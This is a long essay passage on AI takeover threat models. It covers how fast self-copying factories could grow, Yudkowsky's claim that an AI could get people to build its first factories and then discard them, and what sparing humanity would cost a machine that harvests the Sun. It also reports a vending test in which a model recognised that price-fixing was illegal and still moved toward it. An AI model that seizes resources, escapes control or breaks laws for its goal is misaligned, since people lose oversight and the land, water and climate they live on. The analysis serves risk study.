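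Suppose the first self-copying factory, the *seed*, weighs 100 tonnes. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated that everything people have made and still use, including buildings and roads, weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020. After 33 doublings, the seed and its copies would weigh about 860 billion tonnes (100 × 2^33), and they would pass 1.1 trillion during the next doubling. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

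| Doubling time | Time for 33 doublings |
|---|---|
| One week | About 7½ months |
| One month | 2 years and 9 months |
| One year | 33 years |
| Three years | 99 years |
| Five years | 165 years |

Ten doublings before the machines weighed as much as everything people have made, they would weigh less than a thousandth as much. Growing from the size of a large industry to the size of civilization would therefore take ten months if they doubled every month, or fifty years if they doubled every five years.

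Estimates of doubling times cover most of this range. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, along with limits from natural resources. Later work for Forethought used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. The estimate was roughly one doubling a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, actual robot production doubles about every three years on average, but people run most of the factories that make the robots.

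Growth of this kind also needs a lot of energy. If making a tonne of machinery took 5 gigajoules, which is less than a tonne of new steel usually takes, the last 550 billion tonnes would require about 2.75 × 10^21 joules. That is more than four years of the world's current energy use, and with monthly doublings the machines would have to obtain it in a month.

### Taking Mercury apart

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a much larger project in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, starting with one square kilometre of collectors on the planet's surface. They assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy and that a tenth of that energy lifts material into space. They also assume that half the material is suitable for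 collectors, and that making new collectors and putting them in place takes five years.

A square kilometre at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts, which leaves 0.3 gigawatts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules, so the first square kilometre of collector can lift roughly a million tonnes a year. If a square metre of collector weighs 4 kilograms, half of that material makes about 130 square kilometres of new collectors. The five-year delay slows growth, but Armstrong and Sandberg found that the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. Those 31 years include about 55 doublings, or roughly one every seven months.

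On Mercury, the machines never need to buy anything or talk to anyone. But by the same figures, the first square kilometre of collectors weighs 4,000 tonnes, and somebody on Earth has to make and launch it, along with the mining equipment. The calculation also assumes that the machines can already mine, refine and build without help. It is mainly an argument about energy and doesn't show how hard such machines would be to design.

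### What each route requires the system to know

| Route | What the system has to know about | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Prices | It sells cubes for less than it paid |
| Economy | Law | It agrees to an illegal contract for onions |
| Economy | Language | It can't read an order or bargain with a supplier |
| Economy | Trust | It gives discounts to anyone who asks, or pays a supplier that has closed |
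| Physics | Materials | It mines ore that is too poor, or makes parts that crack |
| Physics | Energy | Its machines use more power than its panels supply |
| Physics | Robotics | Its robots can't assemble or repair each other |

The physical knowledge required is enormous, but it rarely goes out of date. A drill that works in one piece of granite will probably work in the next. People adapt, as Anthropic's staff did when they tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. An agent running a business therefore has to keep updating its model of people, while a mining robot can mostly keep using its model of rock once that model is right.

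### The factory's first customers and suppliers

On Earth, the second route begins on land that people own. A 100-tonne seed might fit on a small industrial lot, but somebody has to buy or rent the lot, get a permit, arrange a power supply and order the parts. Epoch AI found that most robot components could keep up with faster production, but that precision reducers currently limit the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, which they do because someone pays them.

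This dependence can last a long time. Suppose the factory starts at 100 tonnes, makes 99 percent of its own mass, and buys the other 1 percent, mainly chips and bearings. Its first doubling takes one tonne of bought parts, and its twentieth takes about 520,000 tonnes. Unless the factory learns to make every part itself, its growth eventually depends on how fast people can supply the rest and whether they are willing to.

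The system might get started by persuading or paying people, as Luna did with the painters, but it would first need everything in the economic half of the table. Or a company might set up the seed and run it, and its lawyers and buyers would provide the knowledge of society, which would require much less of the system.

### Would a mind that broad question its goals?

Some philosophers doubt that a system could know enough to take over the world and still keep a senseless goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two notions of intelligence. Predicting that machines will escape human control requires *general intelligence*, the broad ability people have, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires *instrumental intelligence*, skill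 at finding the means to a given end. So a machine with general intelligence could reconsider a terrible goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might keep the goal but has no obvious way to escape control.

Müller and Cannon are right that people use the word loosely. But an agent that can question a goal won't necessarily change it. It has to judge its goals by some standard, and if that standard is only the number of paperclips, it will still favour making paperclips. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection supplies a better standard, or at least tends to weaken a bad one.

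The vending tests offer a small piece of evidence that a system can recognize a rule and still pursue a goal that conflicts with it. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5, which had to maximize its balance, recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. Müller and Cannon could reply that the model applied a legal label without reflecting on what it was trying to achieve, and a report of its behaviour in a game can't show whether it did.

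Yudkowsky addresses the other half of their argument, about what a machine needs to escape control. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a session after his appearance on the Bankless podcast, a host read out a listener's objection that an AI can't use anybody's atoms without someone to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that getting people to do things is probably the fastest way to begin. People would build the first tiny factories, perhaps without knowing their purpose, "and then you don't need the humans anymore." He expected a fast-thinking system to want its own infrastructure because people are so slow.

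The other host, David Hoffman, objected that this relies on technology that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that it relies on the AI being able to invent it, just as people invented technology that nothing on the savanna had prepared them for. This is the weakest step in his argument. A faster mind can design a gearbox sooner, but it can't make the steel cool faster or speed up the wear on bearings during a test, and nobody knows how much testing such machines would need. Forethought's sequence puts atomically precise manufacturing last, after ordinary robot factories.

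He is more persuasive about what happens once the technology works. People keep cows, he said, partly because cows turn grass into meat and nobody can yet design a replacement. He expects a superintelligence to design better than natural selection does, so it would have no similar reason to keep people. The same reasoning applies to the factory that buys 1 percent of its parts, because the people who make its chips are useful to it only until it can make them itself.

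### A system that knows only science and engineering

Kumar and Garrabrant proposed a kind of system that has studied materials, energy and robotics but knows as little as possible about people. Neither side was discussing such a system. Suppose its objective is to maximize its stock of working machinery.

Müller and Cannon's argument gives some reassurance about a system that doesn't know what a lease is or why a supplier would want payment, because such a system couldn't take over on its own. Yudkowsky's scenario fails for the same reason, since the system couldn't persuade a technician to build the first factory.

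On the other hand, learning metallurgy would not lead the system to consider whether more machinery is worth having. It could become extremely good at designing self-copying factories without developing the reflection that Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence. They accept that a merely instrumental system could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but deny that this would be superintelligence escaping control. That concession covers most of what matters for indifferent optimizers, because a town that loses its river to cool a factory is harmed just as much if the system that designed the factory has narrow abilities.

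Suppose a mining company builds the seed and puts the system in charge of its growth. The company has bought the land and signed contracts for the parts, and the system decides where to dig and what to build. While the system depends on the company, the company can stop it by cancelling an order or cutting the power, and the system has no way to predict this. But it may not need to, because if the company profits from the growth, it has a reason to keep signing contracts.

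If the system learns to make the last part it imports and controls its own power supply, people could stop it only by physically interfering with the machines. A system that knows only engineering would treat a blocked road or a cut cable as a fault to repair, and it could build a second road or bury the cable without realizing that anyone had objected. It would be bad at anticipating a determined opponent, at least until it had seen enough of these faults to find a pattern. People would have decades to notice and act if the doubling time were five years, but if it were a month, the machines might reach a fifth site before the permit for the second had been decided.

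## Birds driven extinct before anyone described them

A system that knew only engineering could ruin a town without having any concept of a town. People did something similar to birds when they settled remote islands. They burned forest to plant crops and brought rats with them, and hundreds of bird species died out before any scientist described them.

Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, estimated that about 1,430 bird species, roughly one in nine, have gone extinct over the last 126,000 years. About 640 of these are known from bones or written records. The other 788, or 55 percent, are estimated extinctions of species nobody has found. For comparison, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, counted at least 680 vertebrate species lost since the 16th century, according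 to Rural 21.

### Counting species that left no record

Cooke and colleagues started with fossils from 69 archipelagos, made up of 1,488 islands that people had settled before 1500. The number of extinct birds found in a place depends partly on how hard people have looked, so they counted publications about fossils from each archipelago. New Zealand had 343 by 2009, when researchers discovered its last known fossil species. It is the only place where scientists think they know every bird that lived there before people arrived.

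The researchers then built a statistical model that predicts how many extinct species are known from an archipelago's fossils. It uses the number of publications and eleven other features, such as the date people arrived, the distance from the mainland and whether the islands had native rodents. They used the model to estimate how many extinct species would be known from each archipelago if people had studied it as thoroughly as New Zealand.

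The model adds one to the number of species and takes the logarithm, so extra research multiplies the sum by some factor. Suppose an archipelago has nine known extinct bird species, and the model implies that New Zealand's level of research would double the sum. It would rise from ten to 20, so the archipelago should have 19 extinct species, ten of them undiscovered. Cooke and colleagues repeated the calculation with more than 1,000 plausible versions of the model. They threw out any result that gave islands more species than a similar area of continent could support.

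The 95 percent credible interval for undiscovered extinctions runs from 685 to 900, but it doesn't include uncertainty about which type of model to use. A second type, used as a check, gave 935. The two models agreed only moderately on which archipelagos had lost the most. Tested on archipelagos that weren't used to fit it, the main model explained 42 percent of the variation. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one archipelago.

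If the total is wrong, it is probably too low. Cooke and colleagues assumed that no undiscovered species had died out on continents or in New Zealand, or anywhere since written records began. Their estimate of 875 total extinctions in the Pacific is near the low end of earlier estimates, which range from about 800 to more than 2,000. They also assumed that people contributed to every extinction, although they name a giant swan on Malta as a likely exception.

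Extinctions peaked at about 80 times the natural rate around 1300, when people were settling the eastern Pacific. This date depends on another assumption, that three quarters of an archipelago's extinctions happened within 200 years of settlement, as they did in New Zealand.

### Hunting, burning and rats

"Undiscovered" here means that no scientist has recorded the species. The islanders may have known many of these birds well, because they hunted birds for meat, fat, bones and feathers. A hunter who caught one of the last flightless rails on an island knew what a rail was, even if he didn't know that this kind lived nowhere else. So we can't assume that all 788 species were wiped out by people who didn't know they existed.

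The other causes fit that description better. Settlers cut and burned forest, planted crops from elsewhere, and brought pigs, dogs, chickens and the Polynesian rat to islands where many birds had evolved without such predators. Cooke and colleagues don't estimate how many species each cause killed, and researchers still disagree about what caused particular extinctions.

Hunting takes the animal's body, which is what Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms describes. A hunter needs to know where the bird nests and how it tries to escape. A farmer who burns a hillside wants the land, and has to understand soil and fire but not the birds in the trees. The loss of eggs to rats was a side effect from which people gained nothing, and it could go on at night in forest that no person ever entered.

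The danger to people is probably more like the burning of the birds' hillside habitat than the hunting of the birds. Eight billion people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that weight of steel in less than three months. A machine gathering raw material would find far more of it in the ground under a city than in the city's inhabitants.

### The causes of losses today

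Land use has also caused more of the recent losses than hunting has. The Ecosystem Services Partnership reports that in its 2019 global assessment, IPBES ranked changes in land and sea use as the direct cause with the largest worldwide effect on nature, followed by direct exploitation of organisms (including hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. But according to a European Commission summary, exploitation, mainly fishing, has done the most damage at sea, and changes in use come second there.

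A later analysis, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), ranked the same two causes first and second but moved pollution up to third. Of more than 45,000 studies screened, it used the 163 that compared at least two of the causes. Climate change and invasive species were significantly less important than the top two causes, though climate change mattered more for which species live together in a place than for the size of their populations.

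Both rankings cover recent decades and all kinds of damage to nature, so they don't show what killed the island birds. A cause that ranks last worldwide can still be deadly on a small island. People have also continued to introduce species. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported an IPBES finding that people have brought more than 37,000 species into new regions, many of them harmful.

### Ants and gorillas

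Writers on AI often compare people's future with what people have done to other species. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this comparison in an online question session that Max Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking said the real risk was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if the area to be flooded contains an anthill, "too bad for the ants." He repeated the passage in his last writings, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

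Hawking's ants are in the same position as the birds on the burned hillside. The engineer wants the valley and has no use for the ants' bodies. The ants die whether he has seen the anthill and doesn't care or has never noticed it.

In the same session, a biologist objected to treating AI as a competing species. He argued that living things compete for resources because evolution selected them for reproduction, and that nobody has selected AI for that. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, but replied with Omohundro's argument that more resources would help it achieve most of them. The comparison with ants therefore illustrates what happens to bystanders if the claim about resources is true, but doesn't by itself support that claim.

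*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the examples of an anthill in the way of a new motorway and of pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon. Farmers use pigs for their bodies and know a lot about them. The paper suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior beings may be. People's treatment of animals doesn't follow that rule very closely, since they eat pigs but set up reserves for rare butterflies, which are far less intelligent.

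In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Stuart Russell (2017) called the trouble with creating something more intelligent than your own species, as the gorillas' ancestors did, the "gorilla problem". In a longer passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he wrote of gorillas that "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He defined the problem as whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

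Even if everybody adored gorillas, their future would still depend on what people decided. The gorilla problem therefore covers more than indifference, but it doesn't explain how the harm would come about. Russell seems to have seen this. In the talk, he said that the queasy feeling about gorillas leaves nothing to do except stop AI research, then asked why better AI might be a catastrophe. His answer was machines that pursue the wrong objective.

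### Where people differ from island birds

Island birds couldn't understand what was happening to them or organize against it, whereas people can protest, sue, cut cables and bomb a factory. Moa also had no influence over the design of the people who hunted them. With AI, people have a say much earlier because they control many aspects of how the systems are built and how much power they receive, as Joe Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

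Carlsmith also questions whether intelligence explains as much as the comparison suggests. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Even people have only limited control over other species, and he thinks it debatable whether intelligence best explains that control. The birds support his doubt in one respect. Rats could not outwit them in any interesting sense, but helped to wipe out some species because those birds had never needed a defence against rats.

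Resistance affects how much an optimizer has to know. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but they would be "none of its concern." Brooks still has a point about knowledge. Settlers could destroy a bird's forest without understanding birds because the birds had no way to stop them. Against people who fight back, a system would need either a good model of them or enough physical strength that their resistance hardly mattered.

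People can also negotiate. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that our inability to talk to ants prevents trade, and disputes the usual explanation that they have nothing to offer anyone so much stronger. If people could offer the ants in a house a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving, both sides would gain. People could make offers to an AI system, so she considers the comparison with ants misleading on this point. But an offer would have no effect on a system with no model of humans, and trade protects people only while it yields more than taking their land, as the earlier village example showed.

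### Why most birds survived

Nearly nine in ten bird species have survived human expansion, in large part because of where they live. More than 80 percent of bird species live on continents, while about 90 percent of recorded extinctions happened on islands. Mountains gave some birds a refuge from hunters. On islands, the most vulnerable species went extinct quickly, and the rate of loss then fell because the remaining birds could live with people.

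A wide range might also give people some protection from an indifferent optimizer. Humans live on every continent and in almost every climate, so they would survive the loss of one valley, or one country. But refuges protect a species only while the stronger party has limited needs or limited reach. Forests in Brazil were no help to an island bird that lived only in one valley, and people would have no refuge either if the optimizer kept spreading until it had used every valley.

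Other species survived because people came to value them. New Zealand's kakapo, a flightless parrot, is still alive because conservationists moved the last birds to islands without predators, even though the species gives them little food or building material. An indifferent optimizer might keep people because they were useful, but it would never protect them because it valued them for their own sake. Even a machine designed to value people as conservationists value the kakapo might not leave them free, since conservationists decided where the kakapo would live.

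People also have a selfish reason to limit the damage, because they depend on the living world. UN Bonn's *The Evidence is Clear* reports a warning from the IPBES assessment's core authors that nature's decline threatens "the fabric of life on which all people and future generations depend." Extinct birds included seed-eaters and large grazers that had shaped the vegetation around them.

That dependence hasn't stopped the damage, partly because its effects are slow. After a forest shrinks, some of its species can survive for centuries before they disappear. Cooke and colleagues cite forecasts of between 226 and 738 further bird extinctions over the next few hundred years, some of them from harm already done. A machine that runs on sunlight and repairs itself would lack even this weak reason for restraint, because it doesn't eat. But as long as it has to buy its chips from people, it has a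 stake in whatever keeps them alive, including their crops.

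## What would make the Earth unlivable, and what sparing it would cost

Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could use the atoms people are made of. If we take him literally, we can calculate how much those atoms would be worth to a machine, and it is very little compared with the land, light and climate that keep people alive.

### Bodies as raw material

All living people weigh about 430 million tonnes, according to Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that the crust under the world's land weighs about 4 × 10^17 tonnes for every kilometre of depth. The top kilometre therefore weighs about a billion times as much as humanity, and the top thousandth of a millimetre weighs about as much as everyone alive.

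Human bodies are also a poor source of energy. Using published analyses of four men, Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, estimated that the body of a 66-kilogram man contains 143,771 kilocalories, or about 9.1 million joules per kilogram. At that rate, all living people together contain about 3.9 × 10^18 joules. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.75 × 10^17 joules per second, so it delivers that much energy in about 22 seconds. Four men are a poor sample of humanity, but even if the true figure were twice as high, sunlight would deliver the same energy in less than a minute.

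Cole also found that a mammoth, a bison or a horse provided far more meat than a person, and noted that people are hard to hunt because they can fight, run and think. A machine would have the same difficulty. One person contains about as much energy as 14 litres of petrol, so to gain energy, the machine would have to use less than that to catch them.

Theorems about regions an agent doesn't care about imply that a maximizer with no stopping point would still eventually use human bodies as a resource if doing so brought a net gain. But it would have very many better resources to use first, and people would probably be dead before it got to their bodies.

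### Living things as ore

Some machines could get more of what they need from living things than from rock. Freitas studied *ecophagy*, the consumption of the natural environment by tiny self-copying robots. Nobody has built such robots, but the designs he considered consist largely of carbon, which makes up about 23 percent of the human body and only 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Living matter would also supply energy, while ordinary rock contains hardly any that the robots could use. People would still be a minor target, since they make up only about one part in 12,000 of his estimate for the weight of all life. Robots built from aluminium or titanium would get more of their material from rock.

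Freitas estimated that the plants and animals on a square metre of land hold about 10^8 joules, roughly ten times the visible sunlight that falls there on a clear day. Burning the whole biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, equal to about six and a half days of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The two estimates use different assumptions, but both come to days of sunlight rather than years. A forest can be burned only once, so solar panels would give a machine more energy in the long run. A machine that needed energy quickly might still burn the forest first and use the energy to build the panels.

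People would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen. Freitas estimates that burning all life on Earth would use only 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Nine doublings of waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam asked how long a planet can stay livable if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing exponentially. Human energy use today averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

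The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount into space. If machines release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that as well. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an extra *q* watts per square metre raises the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, to

*T* = 288 × (1 + *q*/240)^(1/4)

Nine doublings would raise waste heat from 0.04 to 20.5 watts per square meter, or 8.5 percent of the 240 the planet radiates. Absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of radiated power, so the surface would warm by about 6 degrees Celsius. At 24 watts per square meter, or 10 percent, it would warm by 7 degrees.

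| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 °C |
| 9 | 20.5 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 12 | 164 | 40 °C |

Balbi and Lingam used thresholds of 6, 12 and 42 degrees, close to those in the last three rows. The real warming would probably be greater. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In climate models, such feedbacks turn about 1 degree of direct warming from doubled carbon dioxide into about 3. If the ratio stayed the same, nine doublings would warm the Earth by more than 15 degrees.

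The time this takes depends on how fast industry grows. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) put world energy use in 1998 at 12 trillion watts. Today's 0.04 watts per square metre is about 20 trillion watts, so energy use has been doubling roughly every 35 years. At that rate, nine doublings would take about three centuries. If automated industry on today's scale doubled every year, the planet would warm by less than half a degree in the first five years, by 6 degrees after nine years, and by 40 degrees after twelve.

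Balbi and Lingam also considered two ways around the limit, solar power and moving industry into space. A solar panel uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than whatever it covers. But panels take up land, and if they average 40 watts per square metre over day and night, they would cover nearly 90 percent of the world's land after eight doublings of energy use. An industry that keeps growing on the Earth would therefore either overheat the planet or cover its farmland with panels.

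Fresh water could run short much sooner in some places. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a factory that removes a billion watts of heat this way uses about 35,000 tonnes of water a day. Removing all the heat machines produce after nine doublings by evaporation would take more than three times the combined flow of the world's rivers. Coastal factories could use seawater instead, but for an inland factory the river may be the cheapest option.

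### Heat as a warning

Freitas used the same physics to calculate how fast his robots could consume the biosphere. If heat and distance didn't slow them, a single robot and its descendants, each copying itself every 100 seconds, could convert all life in about two hours. But he expected the robots to give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. To keep the planet from warming by more than about 4 degrees, they would have to spread the work over about 20 months. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days.

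Freitas found this somewhat reassuring, because faster robots would produce more heat and people could detect them sooner. Peter McCluskey replied that robots could kill living things without converting them completely. A robot might turn a tenth of the local plants and animals into more robots and store the rest in a "stomach", which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat. Freitas's limit applies to complete conversion, and people would lose their food well before that.

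The warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. People could shut down a factory they control when temperatures rise, but detecting a swarm of hostile robots wouldn't by itself stop it. Freitas assumed that defenders would have comparable technology.

### One part in two billion

These calculations all cover industry on the Earth, but nearly all the Sun's energy goes elsewhere. The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*R*². At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, the Sun's light is spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*², so the Earth's share is (*R*/2*d*)². With *R* at 6.37 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10^−10, or one part in 2.2 billion.

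Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems imply that abundant resources elsewhere don't protect a region if an indifferent agent can still gain by using it. Their work was partly a response to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Yudkowsky, compares sunlight to money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, applied to his fortune, is $77.18. He could easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. He might spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and Yudkowsky thinks what Arnault wants matters much more than how much he has.

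For a machine, sparing the Earth would mean leaving a gap in a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light. The gap would reduce the machine's energy supply very slightly. Without it, the days on Earth would be dark. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would eventually give off the energy they absorbed as infrared, which might keep the Earth from freezing, but crops can't grow on infrared.

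*On Eating the Sun* gives another reason why abundance might not help. The ultimate limit on how much a computer can calculate depends on its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass, and the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. For a machine that could take the Sun apart, most of Tipler's abundance would therefore be in the Sun itself, which life on Earth depends on.

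People mine iron in Australia, although the asteroids contain plenty, because Australia is easier to reach. A machine built on the Earth would probably also start with nearby resources. Resources in space might become easier to reach later, but the machine could then use them as well as the Earth's, and its early factories might already have made the Earth unlivable.

### What sparing people would cost

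A machine that cared about people even very slightly might spare them if doing so took very few resources. Suppose an agent's score is the share of available resources it uses, plus a bonus *w* if people survive, and that sparing them means giving up a share *c*. It scores 1 − *c* + *w* if it spares them and 1 if it doesn't, so it spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, a *w* of one billionth would be enough.

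Sparing people could take much less energy still, depending on what they get to keep. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would sustain all 8 billion people. That figure covers only the energy bodies use. Crops capture very little of the light that falls on them, and today's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland receive about 3 × 10^15 watts, nearly 4,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

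| What people keep | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10^17 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| The sunlight falling on today's cropland | 3 × 10^15 | 1 in 130 billion |
| Only the energy their bodies use | 8 × 10^11 | 1 in 480 trillion |

The options further down would be less pleasant. Lighting only the fields would leave the forests and oceans in the dark. A machine that supplied only the last amount would have to make food some other way and would probably keep people in enclosed habitats. A machine with very slight concern for people might choose the option that used the fewest resources and still counted as keeping them alive.

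Keeping the Earth livable could also delay the machine's first factories. A month's delay would take about one part in 12 billion of the time available to a machine that expected to use its resources for a billion years, but a twelfth of the time available to one that had to finish its task in a year. A machine with goals on a cosmic scale could therefore lose proportionally less by sparing people than one with a modest goal and a tight deadline. Short horizons remove some motives for taking resources, as the sealed-off agent showed, but they make any delay a larger loss.

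Ryan Greenblatt and others think that slight concern or trade might be enough to save some people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he expects that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would kill a large share of humanity but probably not everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also doubts that most people should act differently depending on whether they expect such a takeover to kill 25 percent of people on average or 90 percent.

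### Whether a machine would care even slightly

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing the Earth would take relatively few resources, so he thinks the size of the solar system doesn't matter. If developers could make a machine care about people, 800 billion watts would be enough, and they wouldn't need a large solar system. He believes they can't, but leaves that argument for elsewhere. He adds that random generosity wouldn't help. If Arnault gave away his fortune in $77 gifts to random causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

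This argument holds for goals picked at random, but a system trained on human writing doesn't get its goals that way. People appear on almost every page of its training data, so it is much more likely to have some concern for them than for any particular arrangement of gravel. That concern could still be the wrong kind. A system might value conversations that resemble human ones and produce them with fewer resources by doing without humans. The disagreement is mostly about whether training produces concern for actual people that lasts as the system becomes more powerful. The amount of sunlight a system would give up to spare the Earth doesn't settle this, but it does show how little concern would be needed.

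Trade doesn't require a superintelligence to care about people, but people would have to offer it something worth more than what they use. If they keep all the Earth's sunlight, each person's share is about 22 million watts. Converting a third of that to electricity would yield about 7 million watts, worth more than $6 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people produce that much value now, and a superintelligence might value their work less than employers do. If each person used only 100 watts, that power would be worth about $88 a year at the same rate. That seems much easier to earn, but growing their food and keeping their habitat running would add to the amount.

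Even at $88, someone else might offer the same thing for less. Yudkowsky compares trading for sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from the cookie, he has no reason to pay that much when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

The argument also assumes that at least one machine keeps collecting energy until hardly any is left. Yudkowsky expects this mainly for commercial reasons. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also suggests that a system with a hundred different goals would probably have at least one that more energy would always help it pursue a little better, and that a lazy system might find it easiest to build an assistant that isn't lazy.

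The commercial argument is convincing for systems that do nothing useful, but less so for systems that work hard on a task and stop when it is finished, since customers have a reason to want those. Even if most developers built systems that stop, one machine that never stopped would be enough to take the sunlight.

Yudkowsky sees an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence as a possible answer. According to Mindplex's review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, he and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any laboratory or country that builds a superintelligence without such controls would doom everyone. They don't object to expansion into space itself, and write in a footnote the review quotes that life from the Earth "should eventually go forth and fill the stars", but that people shouldn't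 rush it.

### When the system has no notion of people

Most of the hopeful arguments require the machine to know that people exist. A system without that knowledge couldn't care about people even slightly or accept an offer from them. It would also lack one motive for killing them, which is to stop them from building another superintelligence as a rival. But its factories would still produce heat, and its panels would still block sunlight.

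People could still benefit if the system valued something else that happened to keep them alive. Even a slight preference for leaving forests and oceans as they are would be enough to make it protect much of what people need. A system curious about biology might also spare living things until it had studied them, because they contain the results of billions of years of evolution. But it could preserve samples and use the rest, or learn enough and lose interest.

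The abundance argument is stronger here than the arguments from concern and trade, because a machine can prefer asteroids to the Earth without knowing who lives on the Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, compared with 9 million for Mercury, so a machine building collectors in space might well start with Mercury. But having easier material elsewhere would only delay its use of the Earth. With the same collectors as in the plan to dismantle Mercury, a kilogram of collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun would produce about 110 watts. It would generate the 63 million joules needed to lift it in less than a week, or in about two months if the launch system wasted nine tenths of its energy.

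Abundant resources could protect people permanently if the machine needed only a limited amount and could get all of it elsewhere. Otherwise, people's safety would depend on whether damaging the Earth also interfered with the machine's work. Hotter surroundings make computers harder to cool, so a system that took no account of people might still limit warming to protect its equipment. But much industrial electronics can run at 70 °C or more. Warming of 42 degrees would raise the Earth's average surface temperature to 57 °C, which is too hot for people but within the operating range of much of that equipment.

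## Penalties on side effects that never mention people

Designers could give a system an impact penalty, which lowers its score when it changes the world, instead of relying on it to protect the climate for the sake of its own electronics. If diverting a river would lose the system more points than the water would gain it, a town downstream would keep its water supply even if the system had no information about the town.

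A rule against change can favour people because they have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Leaving it alone is therefore a rough way of respecting what they want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give this explanation in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and credit it to Rohin Shah and colleagues.

### Comparing the world with and without the machine

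Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. *u* is meant to be bounded, so that an enormous gain on the task could never outweigh an enormous impact.

They measured impact against a world in which the AI never turned on. To make such a world possible, they suggested sending the start-up signal through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* means that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* means that it doesn't.

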